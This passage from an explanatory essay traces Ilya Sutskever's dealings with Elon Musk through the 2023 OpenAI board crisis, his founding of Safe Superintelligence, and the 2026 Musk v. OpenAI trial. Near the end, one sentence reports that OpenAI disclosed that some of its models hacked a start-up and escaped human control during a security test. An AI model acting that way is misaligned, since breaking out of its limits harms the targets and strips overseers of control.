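She gave the trial jury the same explanation by video. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that she said the process started when Sutskever confided his concerns to her. She described "a pattern of behavior", with "no one single cause", involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to board oversight.

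WilmerHale also found that the decision came from a loss of trust, and ruled out concerns about product safety, security or the pace of development as causes. Its finding is not conclusive on its own, because the firm was working for a board that had kept Altman and OpenAI published only a summary. But Toner, who had voted to fire Altman and had no obvious reason to protect him, gave the same explanation.

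Sutskever's testimony in May 2026 fits theirs. He told the court that an "environment where executives don't have the correct information" would not help anyone "reach any grand goal". Reuters reports that those goals included creating safe AGI. He was describing harm to the company's ability to do its work, not fear of a particular AI system.

Sutskever's actions after the firing are also hard to reconcile with Musk's guess. If he had seen something dangerous and thought Altman unfit to handle it, in good conscience he should have resisted Altman's return. Instead he signed the staff letter within three days. The alternative was arguably worse, because Altman and most of the researchers might have gone to Microsoft, where OpenAI's nonprofit board would have had no authority over them. But that weekend the directors also discussed a merger in which Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's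 leadership, which someone afraid of what OpenAI had built might have welcomed. Sutskever recalled being "very unhappy" about the idea, while the other directors were much more open to it.

Sutskever told the court that he changed sides and backed Altman's return to save the company, saying, "I felt like I put my life into it." At a meeting after Altman's firing, the executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed if he did not return. As Sutskever remembered it, Toner replied that destroying OpenAI would be consistent with its mission. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which that would be true, but he was sure it wasn't true then.

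Money could also have influenced Sutskever, whose shares in OpenAI were worth about $7 billion by the time of the trial. He said in his deposition that he had not been worried about losing them in 2023. His stake gave him a reason to protect OpenAI on the witness stand, which makes his criticism of its chief executive more credible.

### Whether honesty is a safety matter

The best reply on Musk's behalf is that Toner separated trust from safety too sharply. OpenAI's directors were supposed to ensure that the company developed AGI for everyone's benefit. They could not judge its risks if the chief executive misled them or his own staff, so his honesty mattered for safety even if no dangerous system existed yet. Shear's statement is consistent with this, since he ruled out only a specific disagreement on safety.

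OpenAI had an internal safety board that reviewed new models before release. As one example in his memo, Sutskever accused Altman of lying to Murati about whether Jason Kwon, an OpenAI executive, thought GPT-4 Turbo needed that review. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO*, reports that Murati later testified under oath that Altman had wrongly told her the legal team had cleared a new model to skip the safety board. Asked whether she believed he was telling the truth, she said no.

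Sutskever's 52-page case was weakened by its reliance on secondhand information. Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. He had not spoken to Kwon about the episode and did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the review. He had also written that Y Combinator pushed Altman out for similar behaviour, which he had heard from Murati, who had heard it from another executive. Asked why he had not spoken to the people he named, he said, "It didn't occur to me." He told the lawyers that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

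At the trial Sutskever criticised his fellow directors for rushing, for their inexperience and for accepting "legal advice that wasn't very good". His criticism of the haste is consistent with WilmerHale's finding that the board had acted without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond. The firm concluded that the directors had the right to fire Altman but that his conduct "did not mandate removal". Altman rejected the testimony that he was dishonest, and Bret Taylor, who became chairman after the crisis, testified that Altman had been forthright with him.

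If honesty counts as a safety matter, more of Musk's interpretation is correct. Sutskever had a serious reason, it had some bearing on safety, and the public had a good claim to a better explanation than the directors gave. OpenAI's employees similarly complained in their letter that the board had provided no evidence against Altman. These points hold even if there was no secret discovery. At the DealBook Summit, Musk came closer to Sutskever's actual complaint when he said that "the ring of power can corrupt" and that Altman had it, but he then speculated about a dangerous AI.

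Musk also had a competing product by then, having announced xAI's chatbot, Grok, that month as a rival to ChatGPT. He stood to gain if people believed that OpenAI was hiding something dangerous, and also if its chief scientist left to work for him. But his good opinion of Sutskever predated the crisis, since he had made his "linchpin" remark to Fridman eight days before the firing.

In 2023, Musk thought the whole world should hear why Sutskever judged Altman unfit to lead OpenAI. He had given Sutskever's conscience less weight in 2017, when he ended talks within minutes of Sutskever objecting to his terms.

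## Sutskever's departure, Safe Superintelligence and the 2026 trial

Within four months of the board crisis, Musk and Sutskever were on opposite sides of a legal dispute. Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in early 2024, accusing them of abandoning the nonprofit mission he had helped fund. OpenAI (2024) published a reply on 5 March, and Sutskever was one of its five named authors, with Altman, Brockman, John Schulman and Wojciech Zaremba.

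The five wrote that Musk had agreed OpenAI needed a for-profit arm and had left after failing to get control of it. They also wrote that the nonprofit had raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from everyone else, while its founders had come to expect costs of billions of dollars a year.

OpenAI quoted Sutskever's January 2016 email about the "open" in its name, along with Musk's reply, "Yup", to show that Musk had never expected it to give away its most advanced work. The excerpt omits Sutskever's next remark, that sharing the science was good for recruitment in the short term. The exchange therefore shows that Musk agreed OpenAI would become less open at some point, but not when.

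The reply ended with regret that it had "come to this with someone whom we've deeply admired". A company's answer to a lawsuit is poor evidence of what any one of its authors felt, but the line matches the thank-you note Sutskever had sent Musk in 2018.

### Sutskever's resignation

Rachel Metz (2024) reported in *Key player in on-again, off-again ouster of OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* that Sutskever was leaving OpenAI on 14 May 2024. In his resignation post, which Hetzner (2024) reproduced, he said he was confident that OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AGI under Altman and his colleagues, and that he was leaving for a project that meant a lot to him personally.

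Shortly afterwards, OpenAI disbanded the Superalignment team. According to WIRED, Sutskever later testified that this team had been doing OpenAI's most important work "for the long term". He was probably less confident than his post suggested, if the company was about to close the group whose work he valued most. But he has never publicly given that as his reason for leaving. In his 2025 deposition he said, "I had a big new vision," according to CTech's *Ilya Sutskever breaks silence on OpenAI departure*.

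Musk responded to the resignation by endorsing his earlier remark that Sutskever had been the linchpin of OpenAI's success. The departure was a partial test of that claim. OpenAI did not falter, and by the time of the trial two years later, investors valued it at $852 billion. Sutskever was clearly not indispensable by 2024, although he may have been in 2016. But some of what OpenAI released after he left drew on his work. In a joint announcement, NVIDIA (2026) and Sutskever's new company credit him with leading the research behind o1, OpenAI's first model trained to reason at length before answering, though his company was promoting its own chief executive.

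### A laboratory with nothing to sell

On 19 June 2024, five weeks after resigning, Sutskever announced Safe Superintelligence (SSI). His co-founders were Daniel Gross, who had worked on AI at Apple, and Daniel Levy, a colleague from OpenAI. SSI describes itself as a "straight-shot" laboratory with "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". It planned to sell no intermediate models, whereas most AI companies sell a series of increasingly capable ones and use the income, and the investment it attracts, to pay for the next. SSI says that having no product cycles will protect its work from short-term commercial pressure.

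GZERO Media's *What is “safe” superintelligence?* quotes Sutskever as saying that he meant "safe" as in nuclear safety and not as in "trust and safety", the internet industry's name for policing what users post and see. Nuclear engineers design reactors from the start to prevent rare accidents that could kill a great many people.

SSI's founders applied this idea by promising to work on safety and capabilities "in tandem", advancing capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead. They did not explain how they would measure whether safety was ahead, which is difficult because nobody can test safeguards for a superintelligence on a real one until it exists. SSI has published no research that would let outsiders judge its progress. It also doesn't learn about flaws from millions of people using its models, as other companies do.

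The secrecy follows from Sutskever's 2016 argument for becoming less open as AI got closer, though SSI took it much further than OpenAI ever had. Sutskever has since become less strict about releases, as FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* notes. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that even a straight shot to superintelligence would involve releasing it gradually.

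### SSI's money and Meta's bid

SSI raised billions of dollars without a product. FutureSearch, a forecasting firm, lists a first round of $1 billion in September 2024 at a valuation of $5 billion. In April 2025 SSI raised another $2 billion at a valuation of $32 billion.

Soon afterwards Meta reportedly tried to buy the whole company, and Sutskever turned it down. Gross left for Meta's superintelligence laboratory that summer, and Sutskever replaced him as chief executive while Levy became president. Sutskever had refused a richer employer at least three times, counting the 2012 auction and Google's offer in 2015. He probably gave up less comfort by refusing Meta than he had in the earlier decisions, since he already held a fortune in OpenAI shares.

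Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI, announced its investment in SSI on 27 July 2026. The two companies called it "substantial" but gave no figure. Press reports, including eWeek's *Nvidia Backs Ilya Sutskever’s SSI With Reported $5B Investment* (2026), put it at $5 billion. If that figure is right, SSI's three known rounds total about $8 billion, though Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) gives a total of $7 billion. Nvidia disclosed no valuation, so the latest known valuation in November 2026 was still $32 billion.

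Globes also names Alphabet among SSI's investors, eleven years after its subsidiary Google failed to keep Sutskever.

The Nvidia deal gives SSI access to about ten times as much computing power as before. "We have research that is worthy of scaling up," Sutskever said in the announcement. In 2017 he had similarly argued to Musk for more hardware. A laboratory with about fifty employees can go a long time without selling products, but it still has to pay for computers, and its funders may eventually want something in return. Globes reported in August that some investors were thought to be pressing Sutskever to show progress towards a launch.

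One of them, Gavin Baker of the investment firm Atreides, said that month that SSI would release its first language model within days, but no launch followed. As of 14 November 2026, according to FutureSearch (2026), SSI had released no model, product or paper in its 29 months of existence. FutureSearch estimated an 8% chance that SSI would release or announce anything before the end of the year, and a 42% chance that it would show the public nothing before 2029.

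Musk seems to have made no public comment on SSI that anyone can date and trace. This is a little surprising, because in December 2023 he suggested on X that Sutskever join xAI, and six months later Sutskever founded a competitor instead. Musk may have commented on SSI in private.

### A witness for both sides

Musk dropped his first lawsuit in June 2024 and filed a new one in federal court that August. The new case went to trial in Oakland, California, in April 2026. The defendants were OpenAI, Altman, Brockman and Microsoft. Sutskever was not among them, although he had taken part in the 2017 for-profit talks and signed the "Honest Thoughts" email with Brockman.

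Musk's first lawsuit had left Sutskever out while he was still on OpenAI's staff, so his later departure may not be why Musk spared him again. Musk had always blamed Altman more than Sutskever for the failure of the 2017 talks, and Brockman was still helping to run the company. Sutskever was also more useful to Musk as a witness than as a defendant, since he had written the memo against Altman. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) describes how Musk's lawyers cited testimony from Sutskever, Mira Murati and Helen Toner when they attacked Altman's credibility in cross-examination.

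Sutskever testified for about an hour on 11 May and disclosed that his OpenAI shares were worth about $7 billion. That was less than 1% of the company, but it made him one of its largest known individual shareholders. Because of this stake, Musk's lawyers had asked the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, to let them treat him as a hostile witness. That would have let them ask him leading questions, which lawyers normally can't ask witnesses they have called themselves. Gonzalez Rogers refused but gave both sides extra leeway in questioning Sutskever because of what she called his "unique position".

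The lawyers had a reasonable point about the money, since a victory for Musk could have wiped out much of Sutskever's fortune. Musk wanted the court to undo OpenAI's conversion into a for-profit company, completed in October 2025, and to remove Altman and Brockman from their posts. He also sought as much as $134 billion in damages, which would have gone to OpenAI's nonprofit arm and not to him, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*. The Next Web's *Ilya Sutskever discloses $7bn OpenAI stake during Musk-OpenAI litigation* adds that the size of the stake could support Musk's argument that the conversion had enriched a few insiders.

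Sutskever also had reasons to want OpenAI's leaders to lose. He had tried to remove Altman, and OpenAI's lawyer told the court that he had been estranged from Altman and Brockman ever since. His evidence for the company is more believable because it went against any grievance he still had, as is his evidence against Altman because it went against his financial interest.

### Whether Sutskever promised Musk a nonprofit

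Musk's main claim was that the founders had taken his donations on the understanding that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit. Chat GPT Is Eating the World quotes Sutskever as answering, "I made no such promise," and explaining that OpenAI's mission was larger than its legal structure.

Sutskever could speak with authority only about his own promises, and Musk accused Altman and Brockman of breaking theirs. Part of the written record is also awkward for Sutskever. After the talks broke down in September 2017, he and Brockman told Zilis that they would continue with the nonprofit, and Musk could fairly have taken that as an assurance.

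Still, agreeing to continue with a nonprofit is not the same as promising never to change it. The dates also weaken Musk's case. He had given his $38 million by May 2017, four months before that message, so the message can't have prompted his donations. He would have needed to show an earlier promise, and Sutskever's denial is evidence that he, at least, didn't make one.

Sutskever also told the court that OpenAI changed because it needed far more money than donors had given. A machine on the scale of the human brain would cost "a lot of dollars", he said, as WIRED reported. He recalled a consensus among those involved that OpenAI should become a for-profit. The 2017 emails support him, since Musk was part of that consensus until the founders disagreed about who would be in charge. They don't show that Musk would have accepted the company OpenAI became, with Microsoft as a major owner.

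Sutskever helped Musk argue that Altman was unfit to run OpenAI, but that was not the legal question. Sutskever's testimony helped the defendants on whether anyone had promised Musk a permanent nonprofit.

### The verdict and the appeal

The nine jurors reached a verdict on 18 May, after a three-week trial and less than two hours of deliberation. They found that Musk had missed the legal deadline for bringing his claims, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. The verdict was only advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers accepted it the same day and dismissed the claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*.

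The defendants had argued throughout that Musk waited too long to sue. He had known about plans for a for-profit company since 2017, and Satya Nadella testified that Musk had never expressed misgivings about Microsoft's investment. Because the jurors decided the case on timing, they did not rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission or whether anyone had made Musk a promise. The verdict therefore does not show whether they believed Sutskever.

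Musk said he would appeal and called Gonzalez Rogers a "terrible activist Oakland judge" who had used the jury "as a fig leaf". It is unclear how far the appeal has progressed.

### Musk's regret about the race

In July 2026 Musk told The Economist that by founding OpenAI he had sped up the AI race he wanted to slow. By then he sounded more resigned than alarmed about AI, and his advice was to "enjoy the ride". The day after the interview, OpenAI revealed that some of its most advanced models had hacked a start-up and escaped human control during a security test, according to The News International's *Musk says 'enjoy the ride' on AI, hours before control crisis* (2026).

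This remark is hard to reconcile with Musk's pride in recruiting Sutskever. Musk has said that OpenAI would not exist without him and that Sutskever was the linchpin of its success. If he is right about that, and also right that OpenAI accelerated the race, then recruiting Sutskever from Google was one of the most consequential things he did to bring about what he now regrets. He can't consistently claim the recruitment as an achievement and leave it out of his account of the race.

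Musk could answer that leaving Sutskever at Google in 2015 would have been worse. Google already owned DeepMind and would have kept one of the best researchers in the field, and Musk's great fear at the time was that it would develop AGI with no serious rival. A rival was bound to speed up the race, but he could regret that and still think the hire was right if he feared Google's dominance more. He does not seem to have said whether he now thinks the faster race or Google's dominance was the greater danger, and there is no sign that he has spoken publicly about Sutskever since the trial.
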